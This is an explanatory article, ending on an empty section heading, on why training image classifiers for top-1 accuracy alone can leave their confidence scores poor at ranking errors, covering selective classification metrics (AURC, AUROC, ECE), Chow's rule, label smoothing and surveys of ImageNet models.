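# Why training for top-1 accuracy alone can leave a model poor at selective classification and uncertainty ranking

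## Accuracy, calibration and error ranking

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as labelling a photograph "cat" or "lorry". The usual measure of its quality is top-1 accuracy, the share of inputs for which the model's highest-scoring class is correct. Most classifiers also give each prediction a confidence score, which people use to decide which predictions to act on and which to check by hand. Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how well the scores serve this purpose. Two models can make the same number of mistakes even if one gives its mistakes low scores and the other gives them high scores.

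Researchers and engineers mostly choose between training recipes by top-1 accuracy. A recipe is the full set of training choices: the loss, targets, data augmentation, optimiser, schedule and rule for picking which saved checkpoint to keep. A more accurate recipe can produce a model whose confidence scores are worse at identifying errors. The best-studied case is label smoothing, a common technique that moves a small share of the target probability from the labelled class to all classes equally. Researchers disagree about whether to change the training or keep the model and compute a better confidence score from its outputs.

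The argument depends on distinguishing accuracy from calibration and error ranking. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Error ranking is how well its confidence scores place correct predictions above wrong ones.

### Selective classification

For an input $x$, a neural network classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that sum to one:

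$$\pi_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the one with the largest logit, and its probability, here 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Other functions of the logits, such as the gap between the two largest, can also serve as confidence scores, but Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, call the MSP arguably the most popular choice.

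*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which tested maximum softmax probability (MSP) on vision, language and speech tasks, did much to establish it as the baseline. Wrong predictions tended to have a lower MSP than correct ones, so the score was useful for finding errors. But it was misleading when read as the probability that a prediction was correct. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, wrong predictions had an average MSP of 80%, and a network for reading handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%.

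In selective classification, the model answers only when its confidence score $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $t$. Otherwise it abstains, or the case is referred elsewhere. In the standard example, from medicine, a network reads a scan and its diagnosis is accepted if the score is high enough; otherwise the scan goes to a doctor.

Two quantities describe how such a system performs on $N$ test cases. Write $e_i = 1$ if prediction $i$ is wrong and $e_i = 0$ if it is right, and let $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equal 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers:

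$$\phi(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \ge t\}$$

Selective risk is the error rate among the answers that pass:

$$R(t) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i \, \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \ge t\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \ge t\}}$$

If 700 of 1,000 scans pass the threshold and 14 of those 700 diagnoses are wrong, coverage is 70% and selective risk is 2%. If the threshold is low enough for every scan to pass, coverage is 100% and selective risk is one minus accuracy.

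The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves through its whole range. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) drew this curve for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The network was wrong on 29% of images at full coverage, but on only about 6% of the half it was more confident about. They also drew the best possible curve for the same predictions. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the risk on this curve stays at zero up to 71% coverage, which is the network's accuracy.

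A practitioner usually wants one point on the curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, took a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 93.5% and searched for a threshold that would hold the error rate to 1%. On fresh test images, the network then answered 78.6% of the time and was wrong on 0.92% of its answers. They noted that for this use the score must give a coherent ranking but need not be a true probability.

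### Measuring error ranking

To compare many models, researchers reduce the curve to one number, most often the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, writes it as the integral of selective risk over coverage from 0 to 1. On a finite test set, sort the predictions from most to least confident and let $e_{(j)}$ be the error indicator of the one in place $j$. If no two scores tie, then

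$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}, \qquad R_{(i)} = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i} e_{(j)}$$

Lower is better. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the number as the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

The other common measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel used it for error detection, where it equals the chance that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than a random wrong one. With $N_c$ correct and $N_w$ wrong predictions, and with ties counting half,

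$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_w}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \left( \mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) > g(x_j)\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) = g(x_j)\} \right)$$

AUROC for error ranking measures how well a confidence score separates a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones. A score unrelated to correctness gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Medical papers often report a different AUROC, which measures how well a model's output separates sick patients from healthy ones. A high value there is not evidence of good error ranking.

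Suppose models P and Q answer the same ten questions and each gets eight right, so both have 80% accuracy. P's two errors are its second and fifth most confident answers, while Q's are its two least confident.

| Place by confidence | P's answer | P's selective risk down to here | Q's answer | Q's selective risk down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0% | right | 0% |
| 2 | wrong | 50% | right | 0% |
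| 3 | right | 33% | right | 0% |
| 4 | right | 25% | right | 0% |
| 5 | wrong | 40% | right | 0% |
| 6 | right | 33% | right | 0% |
| 7 | right | 29% | right | 0% |
| 8 | right | 25% | right | 0% |
| 9 | right | 22% | wrong | 11% |
| 10 | right | 20% | wrong | 20% |

At 50% coverage, P has a selective risk of 40% and Q has a selective risk of 0%. A user who kept only the more confident half of P's predictions would have twice the error rate of a user who kept them all. Top-1 accuracy measures only the bottom row, which is the same for both.

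The AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer ranks higher. Eight correct answers and two wrong ones make 16 pairs. In P's list, one correct answer ranks above the error in place 2 and three rank above the error in place 5, so 4 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.25. In Q's list, all 16 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 1. Averaging the selective-risk columns gives an AURC of about 0.277 for P and 0.031 for Q. A random ordering would give a selective risk near 20% at every coverage and an AURC of about 0.2, so P's scores rank the answers worse than chance.

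AURC punishes confident errors much more heavily than hesitant ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) rewrites the sum so that each error has its own weight, and in the notation used here an error in place $k$ adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

With ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.293, compared with 0.01 for an error in last place, because a confident error stays among the accepted answers at almost every threshold, while a doubtful one drops out as soon as the threshold rises a little. P's error in second place accounts for 0.193 of P's total of 0.277.

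Unlike AUROC, AURC also depends on accuracy. If two models each give every input the same score, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 20%, both have an AUROC of 0.5 because neither ranks its inputs, but their AURCs are 0.2 and 0.8. A training recipe can therefore improve AURC just by reducing errors, without improving ranking, and researchers have proposed adjusted summaries such as NAURC (normalised AURC) and AUGRC (the area under a generalised risk-coverage curve). Conversely, a model that is usually wrong can still have an AUROC of 1. When two risk-coverage curves cross, as Cattelan and Silva point out, which model is better depends on the coverage one needs, which a single area cannot show.

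### Calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain calibration with 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. A perfectly calibrated model meets this condition at every confidence level $p$:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid g(x) = p) = p$$

Nobody can check that exactly on a finite test set, so researchers sort predictions into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

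$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ their accuracy and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Zero is the best value.

A model can have perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless for selective classification. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC for distinguishing correct answers from errors is 0.5, because any confidence threshold accepts either all of its predictions or none.

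ECE does not depend on the order of predictions within a bin, so a model whose scores vary can also have an ECE of zero and rank its errors poorly. Suppose P and Q both assign the ten scores 0.845, 0.835 and so on down to 0.755, which average 0.8, and all ten fall in one bin. Both models then have an accuracy and an average confidence of 0.8 in that bin, so both have an ECE of zero, though P's AUROC is 0.25 and Q's is 1.

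Scores can also be badly calibrated and still rank predictions well. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, give the example of raising every score to the 1,000th power. A confidence of 0.999 becomes about 0.37 and a confidence of 0.99 becomes about 0.00004, so the new scores make no sense as probabilities. But the predictions stay in the same order, so AUROC, AURC and the whole risk-coverage curve don't change. The same is true of any strictly increasing change to the scores, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also notes for language models. A calibration method that only rescales the scores without reordering them therefore leaves the ranking error unchanged, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) shows.

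Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, can change how the MSP ranks inputs, but only when there are three or more classes. It divides all logits by one constant $T$ before the softmax. With two classes, the MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, so dividing by $T$ preserves the ranking. For a three-class example, take one input with logits 1, 0 and −10 and another with logits 1.6, 0 and 0. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.71 at $T = 1$, but 0.88 and 0.92 at $T = 0.5$, which reverses their order. The predicted class of each input is unchanged, so accuracy is too.

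Papers on selective classification do not always distinguish calibration from error ranking. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of clinical data, calls good calibration "a core requirement for selective prediction". That is true if the user reads the threshold as a probability, for instance by accepting everything above 0.95 in the belief that at least 95% of it will be right. If the user instead sets the threshold by measuring selective risk on held-out cases, as Xia and colleagues describe, only the order of the confidence scores matters.

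### Cases where the measures disagree

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, describe two hypothetical models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. The first is right 95% of the time and assigns every prediction a confidence of 0.95. The second is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong.

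| Measure | 95% accurate model | 40% accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.4 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | about 0.23 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage with no errors | 0% | 40% |

An investor who uses the 40% accurate model with a threshold of 0.5 trades on 40% of its predictions and never loses. With the 95% accurate model, every trade carries a 5% risk of loss, and no threshold reduces it. Yet the 95% accurate model scores better on accuracy, ECE and AURC. (Galil and colleagues report an AURC of 0.12 for the 40% accurate model; the standard formula gives 0.23, which does not change the ranking.) It also scores better on cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class (0.23 against 0.93).

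The example is deliberately extreme, and it does not show that the 40% model is better in general. Out of 100 shares, that model gives 40 correct calls and no wrong ones, while the 95% model gives 95 correct and 5 wrong. Someone who must make a call on every share should use the 95% model. Galil and colleagues use a weather forecast to make a similar point, that when abstaining is impossible, calibrated probabilities are useful and ranking is not.

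Cervical screening provides a less artificial example. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) trained two small networks to classify 917 cell images as normal or abnormal, intending doubtful images to go to a specialist. They compared the better network with an ensemble that averages both networks' probabilities. Accuracy was 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the ensemble, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ensemble's AURC was half as large, 0.0022 against 0.0045, and was lower in all five rounds of cross-validation. Its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.034 against 0.025. Albzour and Lam argue that averaging moves the scores towards the middle of the range, which makes them less accurate as probabilities but also lowers the confidence of mistakes that only one network makes.

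The single network covered 18.3% of the 917 images before its first error, and the ensemble covered 72.8%. This is the most striking result, but it needs some caution because one mistake ranked after 168 correct answers determined the single network's figure, and the ranking pools scores from five separately calibrated rounds. The steady difference in AURC is firmer evidence, though it too rests on a small dataset. The ensemble also missed more abnormal cells than the single network (14 against 10), and AURC doesn't reflect that missing an abnormal cell is more serious than a false alarm.

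### Chow's rule

The best possible confidence score is the largest true class probability, a classical result that C. K. Chow published in 1970. If the true probability $P(y \mid x)$ of every class is known for every input, Chow's rule is to predict the most probable class and to answer only if its probability is above a threshold.

A classifier that predicts the most probable class for input $x$ makes an error with probability $1 - \max_y P(y \mid x)$. If an error incurs a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of $\varepsilon$, answering is worthwhile exactly when that probability is below $\varepsilon$. Franc and colleagues proved that ranking inputs by their probability of error is also optimal when the loss for abstaining can't be specified, whether the aim is the greatest coverage within a limit on selective risk or the lowest selective risk at a required coverage. For example, if a system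 accepts an input with a 10% chance of error and rejects an equally common one with a 5% chance, swapping them lowers the risk without changing coverage. Their proof also covers classifiers that don't always choose the most probable class. The best score for such a classifier is the true probability of the class it predicts, or any strictly increasing function of that probability.

Even ranking inputs by the true probability of their most likely class does not generally give an AUROC of 1. Suppose this probability is 0.9 on half of all inputs and 0.7 on the other half. The best classifier is then right 80% of the time. Chow's rule accepts the 0.9 half first, so selective risk at 50% coverage is 10%, but the AUROC is only about 0.66 because some errors are due to chance and no score could predict them. A model that gives all these inputs a confidence of 0.8 has the same accuracy and is perfectly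 calibrated, but it cannot rank them, and accepting half at random gives a selective risk of 20%. The model is still calibrated because calibration only requires scores to be right on average over inputs that share a score, whereas Chow's rule needs the right probability for each input, or at least the right order.

A real network's MSP is only an estimate of the probability that its prediction is correct. This makes it the natural default, but the guarantee does not apply to it. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the class probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Estimation errors can harm the ranking when they differ between inputs. For example, a network that gives 0.95 to a prediction with a true chance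 of 0.7 of being correct, and 0.85 to one with a true chance of 0.9, will accept the less reliable one first. A network that inflates all its probabilities along the same increasing curve still ranks its predictions in the same order.

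## The argument that accuracy alone leaves error ranking unprotected

Top-1 accuracy depends only on which logit is largest. The MSP also depends on how far that logit is above the others, which accuracy doesn't measure. A model chosen for accuracy alone could therefore rank its errors in any order. However, networks learn by minimising cross-entropy, which does depend on the probabilities and in theory protects the ranking completely. This protection weakens when data is limited, when the targets are altered, and when trained models are selected by accuracy.

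### Rescaling the logits

Multiply all the logits of one input by a positive number $c$. The largest logit is still the largest, so the prediction stays the same, but the MSP becomes

$$\text{MSP}(c) = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-c\,(z_{\hat{y}} - z_j)}}$$

where $z_{\hat{y}}$ is the largest logit. As $c$ grows, the terms for the losing classes shrink towards zero and the MSP rises towards 1. As $c$ approaches zero, every term approaches 1 and the MSP falls towards $1/K$, the probability that a uniform guess gives each class. The MSP moves continuously between these limits, so some value of $c$ produces any MSP between them. If each input can have its own $c$, and no input has a tie for its largest logit, the inputs can be put in any order of confidence without changing a single prediction.

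A three-class model classifies inputs A and B correctly but assigns input C, which belongs to the second class, to a different class.

| Input | Prediction | Logits | MSP | Multiplier | New logits | New MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 1, 0.25, 0 | 0.54 |
| B | right | 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.63 |
| C | wrong | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 |

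Accuracy stays at two thirds, but the wrong answer moves from the lowest confidence to the highest, so AUROC falls from 1 to 0. For a user who accepts only the most confident answer, selective risk rises from 0% to 100%.

On a large test set with error rate $r$, the best ordering gives an AURC of $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$ and the worst gives $r(1 - \ln r)$. AURC can therefore range from about 0.02 to 0.52 at 80% accuracy, and from about 0.005 to 0.33 at 90%. Higher accuracy narrows the range, but a 90% accurate model with the worst ordering still has about fifteen times the AURC of an 80% accurate model with the best ordering.

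An ordinary network can scale its logits differently for different inputs. Its last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, plus a constant called the bias. Without the biases, doubling an input's features doubles its logits. Cattelan and Silva note that the size of an input's logits can act as a temperature specific to that input, which is why rescaling them after training can sometimes repair a bad ranking. Ordinary temperature scaling uses the same constant for every input, so it can reorder inputs much less.

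### What cross-entropy guarantees

Unlike accuracy, cross-entropy changes when the logits are rescaled. In the example above, its average over the three inputs rises from 0.55 to 1.07.

Cross-entropy belongs to a class of measures called strictly proper scoring rules. A scoring rule grades a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper, according to Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution that the outcome really follows. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, state the condition for losses, where lower is better. If $q$ holds the true class probabilities, $p$ the predicted ones, and $\ell(p,q)$ is the expected loss, then

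$$\ell(q,q) \le \ell(p,q), \quad \text{with equality only when } p = q$$

Cross-entropy meets this condition because its expected value splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_{k} q_k \ln p_k \;=\; -\sum_{k} q_k \ln q_k \;+\; \sum_{k} q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first part depends only on the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the prediction equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise.

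Accuracy, treated as a scoring rule, is proper but not strictly proper. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that predicts exactly these values is right 70% of the time. So is a model that predicts 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and so is one that predicts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. But their expected cross-entropies are 0.80, 1.40 and 1.00, respectively.

A model that minimised expected cross-entropy over all possible functions would therefore output the true probabilities for every input. It would have the highest possible accuracy, and by Chow's rule no other confidence score could rank its predictions better than the MSP. So accuracy and error ranking don't conflict in principle. Poor ranking arises because real training falls short of this ideal.

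### Where the guarantee fails

Real models can't represent every function, so minimising cross-entropy can leave them badly calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that this can happen even with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. In their example, one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 on a line and the other from −1 to 3. The two classes are equally likely between −1 and 1, so the correct probability there is 0.5, but the fitted curve equals 0.5 only at zero.

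The ranking still works in this case because the model is most confident on the points outside the overlap, which it always gets right. The ranking would fail if a fifth of the labels beyond 2 and below −2 were switched to the other class. Logistic regression would still be most confident there, because its confidence can only grow with distance from the boundary, so it would rank these unreliable predictions above the perfectly reliable ones nearer the middle.

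Błasiok and colleagues also prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its outputs can lower its expected loss. They suggest that networks trained on massive datasets come close to meeting this condition, because reducing their training loss reduces their loss on new data by almost the same amount. But calibration does not ensure that a model ranks its predictions well by uncertainty.

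Label smoothing also alters the training targets, so the loss is minimised by a mixture of the true distribution $q$ and equal probabilities for all classes, $(1-\alpha)q + \alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the share of probability moved and $K$ is the number of classes. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.8101 and one of 0.7 becomes 0.6301. The order is unchanged, so a perfectly fitted model would rank its errors as well as before. As Xia and colleagues point out, the harm arises because a real model fits some inputs better than others.

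Finite data cause a different problem, because a large network can often classify nearly all of its training examples correctly. Guo and colleagues explain that the network can then lower its training loss further by becoming more confident, and that this confidence carries over to new inputs that it gets wrong. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) analyses why the weights keep growing then. In one of the paper's training runs, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

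Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a 110-layer ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-100. When they cut the learning rate tenfold after 250 passes through the training data, the test error and the cross-entropy both dropped immediately. Cross-entropy then climbed for the rest of training, while the error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had learned to classify better "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". They also found that strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

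These results from 2017 show that accuracy and probability quality can diverge, but not that error ranking got worse. Cross-entropy can rise just because a network becomes too confident about everything, which may barely change the order of its predictions. To separate the two effects, Berta and colleagues divide the loss into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible adjustment of the model's output probabilities, and it measures how much information those outputs carry about the correct class. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, refinement error reached its minimum at a later epoch than the total loss did, so stopping when the loss began to rise would have given up useful information.

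That finding is a reason to train for longer, but not to use accuracy to decide when to stop. Berta and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which epoch to keep. On the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, choosing by validation accuracy often gave poor cross-entropy, even after temperature scaling. On image datasets, choosing by the loss after temperature scaling gave a low test loss more consistently than choosing by accuracy. Temperature scaling removes most general overconfidence, so the remaining difference suggests that choosing by accuracy sometimes kept epochs with less informative probabilities. This is indirect evidence about error ranking, because refinement error covers all the classes and also falls when accuracy improves.

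### How researchers choose recipes

People usually compare finished models by accuracy, even when every candidate was trained on cross-entropy. For example, PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a revised recipe for training ResNet-50 in torchvision, PyTorch's image library. It lists how much each change added to top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Together, the changes raised accuracy from 76.130% to 80.858%.

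| Ingredient | What it changes | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate changes | Larger batches and a smoother schedule | 0.364 |
| TrivialAugment | Distorts training images at random | 0.312 |
| Longer training | 600 epochs instead of 90 | 1.800 |
| Random erasing | Erases patches of some images | 0.190 |
| Label smoothing | Softens the targets, with α = 0.1 | 0.318 |
| Mixup | Blends two images and their labels | 0.118 |
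| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels | 0.278 |
| Weight decay tuning | Weakens the penalty on large weights | 0.526 |
| FixRes mitigation | Trains on smaller crops | 0.160 |
| Weight averaging | Keeps a running average of the weights | 0.254 |
| Inference resizing | Resizes test images differently | 0.224 |
| Repeated augmentation | Uses four distorted copies of each image | 0.184 |

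The PyTorch team warns that its search was less orderly than the table suggests. For most steps, the table gives the best of three runs by top-1 accuracy, and the team kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy. The team reports top-1 and top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest-scoring ones), but no calibration error, cross-entropy or measure of error ranking. The omission is odd for label smoothing, which the team justifies as a way to stop the model becoming overconfident but evaluates only by its 0.318-point gain in accuracy. PyTorch's sample code for the new models even prints the MSP as a percentage next to the predicted class.

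Label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix all alter the targets, and together they account for 0.714 of the 4.728 points. Reducing weight decay to a fifth of its old value added another 0.526. Guo and colleagues had found that calibration got worse as weight decay was reduced, although their experiment used a different dataset and far less regularisation of other kinds. PyTorch's figures don't show whether calibration also got worse here.

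In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) explicitly described progress in image classification as maximising accuracy, which they wrote as a function of architecture, training procedure and measurement noise. Their three recipes, A1, A2 and A3, trained a ResNet-50 for 600, 300 and 100 epochs and reached 80.4%, 79.8% and 78.1% accuracy. They took more care than most over noise, repeating A2 with 100 random seeds and checking the results on a second test set, but they judged the recipes' ingredients by top-1 accuracy.

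They kept label smoothing in A1, where it raised accuracy from 80.22% to 80.38%, and left it out of A2 and A3, where it lowered accuracy by 0.27 and 0.07 points. A difference as small as the gain in A1 could easily be chance when comparing two single runs, because accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.14 points across ten seeds. Label smoothing acts directly on a model's confidence, so this choice could affect a user who needs to reject errors far more than 0.16 points of accuracy would.

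By then label smoothing was already a common default. Wightman and colleagues list a value of 0.1 for DeiT, an image transformer, and use the same value in all four of their alternative recipes. NVIDIA's ResNet-50 training code also defaults to 0.1. The recipes for Swin, another image transformer, and ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network, use label smoothing too. Xia and colleagues say it is so routine on ImageNet that the papers introducing the EfficientNet family of convolutional networks don't mention it. Many people who download these models therefore get the effects of label smoothing without choosing it.

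The rescaling argument shows that accuracy-driven recipes can harm error ranking, and the history of recipe design shows that the usual selection process would not catch the harm. Neither proves that these recipes usually harm ranking. A recipe that brings a model closer to the true probabilities could improve both accuracy and ranking.

More accurate models are not necessarily worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues (2017) found that deeper and wider networks made fewer errors but were worse calibrated. However, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found some of the newest and most accurate image models among the best calibrated. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 models and found that more accurate ones tended to have lower calibration error.

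Hesse and colleagues also tested the A1, A2 and A3 recipes on 19 architectures. Average calibration error was 0.0030 for A1 and 0.0026 for A2, compared with 0.0044 for standard training and 0.0048 for A3. On corrupted images, such as blurred or heavily compressed ones, models kept about 50% of their normal accuracy under standard training but only 6% under A1 and A2. The recipes had been chosen by accuracy, without measuring calibration or robustness to corruption. Error ranking was not among the nine qualities in the study, so whether the recipes improve or worsen it has to be measured separately.

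## Evidence that accuracy-driven recipes weaken error ranking

Surveys of released models found that a model's accuracy barely predicts how well it ranks its errors. Many training recipes include label smoothing because it raises accuracy, but it made the ranking worse in controlled experiments that retrained one network with a single part of the recipe changed.

### Surveys of released models

Galil and colleagues measured error ranking in 523 ImageNet classifiers from torchvision and timm, another public library of image models. With the MSP as the confidence score, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one wrong prediction, the worst model therefore gives the wrong one higher confidence about 23% of the time, and the best model about 12%.

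The worst model by this measure was EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network. Galil and colleagues compared it with ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer (ViT). EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC, but its selective accuracy (one minus selective risk) doesn't exceed 95% at any coverage, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM stays above 95% at all coverages below 50%. Someone who needs fewer than 5% of accepted answers to be wrong would therefore have to use the less accurate model, which could answer almost half of all images.

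Raising the confidence threshold normally removes errors faster than correct answers. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, this stops too early, leaving an error rate of at least 5% even among its most confident predictions. AURC doesn't show this problem clearly because it averages over all coverages, including high ones, where a more accurate model has an advantage.

However, a model can be accurate and still rank its errors well. The best ViT reached 99% selective accuracy at 47% coverage and 95% at 80% coverage. The model with the highest AUROC was also the fourth most accurate of the 523.

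Across the whole collection, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.03. This statistic compares two rankings of the same models. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are reversed, and 0 if they show no consistent relation. Within single architecture families, the correlation was often strong, but it was positive in some families and negative in others. The table gives it for some of the larger families, along with the correlation between accuracy and calibration, where a positive value means that more accurate models had a lower ECE.

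| Family | Models | Accuracy and AUROC | Accuracy and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 50 | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| ResNet | 33 | −0.28 | −0.22 |
| ViT, best-performing recipes | 31 | 0.84 | −0.17 |
| XCiT, without distillation | 28 | −0.68 | 0.89 |
| ViT, other recipes | 26 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| DLA | 10 | 0.64 | −0.90 |

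Choosing the most accurate member of a family would therefore tend to improve error ranking among the best ViTs and worsen it among the EfficientNetV2 models. In the XCiT family of transformers, the more accurate models were better calibrated but worse at ranking their errors, while the DLA family of convolutional networks showed the opposite pattern. Some of these families are small, so their exact correlations deserve little weight, but the correlations also differ in sign among the larger families.

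One objection to such comparisons is that a model can raise its AUROC by making more mistakes. Suppose its four predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The AUROC is 0.67, because two of the three correct answers rank above the error. If the last answer becomes wrong too, accuracy falls from 75% to 50% but AUROC rises to 1. Galil and colleagues reply that the example is artificial, since a model that changed its prediction would probably change its confidence too. They add that a correlation of 0.03 shows that AUROC does not generally favor inaccurate models. The objection does not apply to the comparison between EfficientNet-V2-XL and ViT-B/32-SAM, because selective accuracy counts the actual errors among accepted answers.

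Smaller studies have found similar mismatches between error ranking and measures of performance other than top-1 accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained to withstand adversarial attacks, which are small image changes designed to cause errors. With basic data augmentation, two of the methods with the highest accuracy under attack had comparatively poor AUGRC on attacked images. AUGRC improves with both accuracy and ranking quality, so a poor value despite high accuracy points to poor ranking. When the test combined clean and attacked images, a method with lower accuracy under attack had the best AUGRC of the existing methods.

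*Med-AR* (2026) compared ways of pretraining models to recognise conditions in chest X-rays. On the public CheXpert dataset, Med-AR-2B separated positive from negative cases less well than Med-CLIP but had a better excess AURC. Excess AURC is a model's AURC minus the lowest AURC that any ordering of the same predictions could achieve. This reduces the influence of accuracy but doesn't remove it. In an example from Galil and colleagues, two models with no ranking ability get different scores, 0.178 at 80% accuracy and 0.318 at 20% accuracy.

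### Accuracy and calibration

Calibration is also only loosely related to accuracy. Among the 326 models that Hesse and colleagues tested, more accurate models tended to have lower calibration error, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Calibration error tended to rise with accuracy among convolutional networks and fall with accuracy among transformers, though neither correlation was significant.

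Hesse and colleagues reproduced most of the conflicting results from earlier studies by restricting their collection to models like those used in each study. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in which models the studies included.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six types of model on ImageNet and found that the three newer types were more accurate but worse calibrated than the three older ones. For example, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 0.094, while a ViT was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. The newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied, whereas Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were overconfident.

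Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence with a single constant, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021. This removed most of the calibration error and left ConvNeXt better calibrated than the ViT, reversing their original order. ConvNeXt's original ECE came mostly from probabilities that were too low overall, which need not affect how it ranks its errors. Neither Hekler and colleagues nor Hesse and colleagues measured error ranking itself.

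### Why surveys cannot isolate a cause

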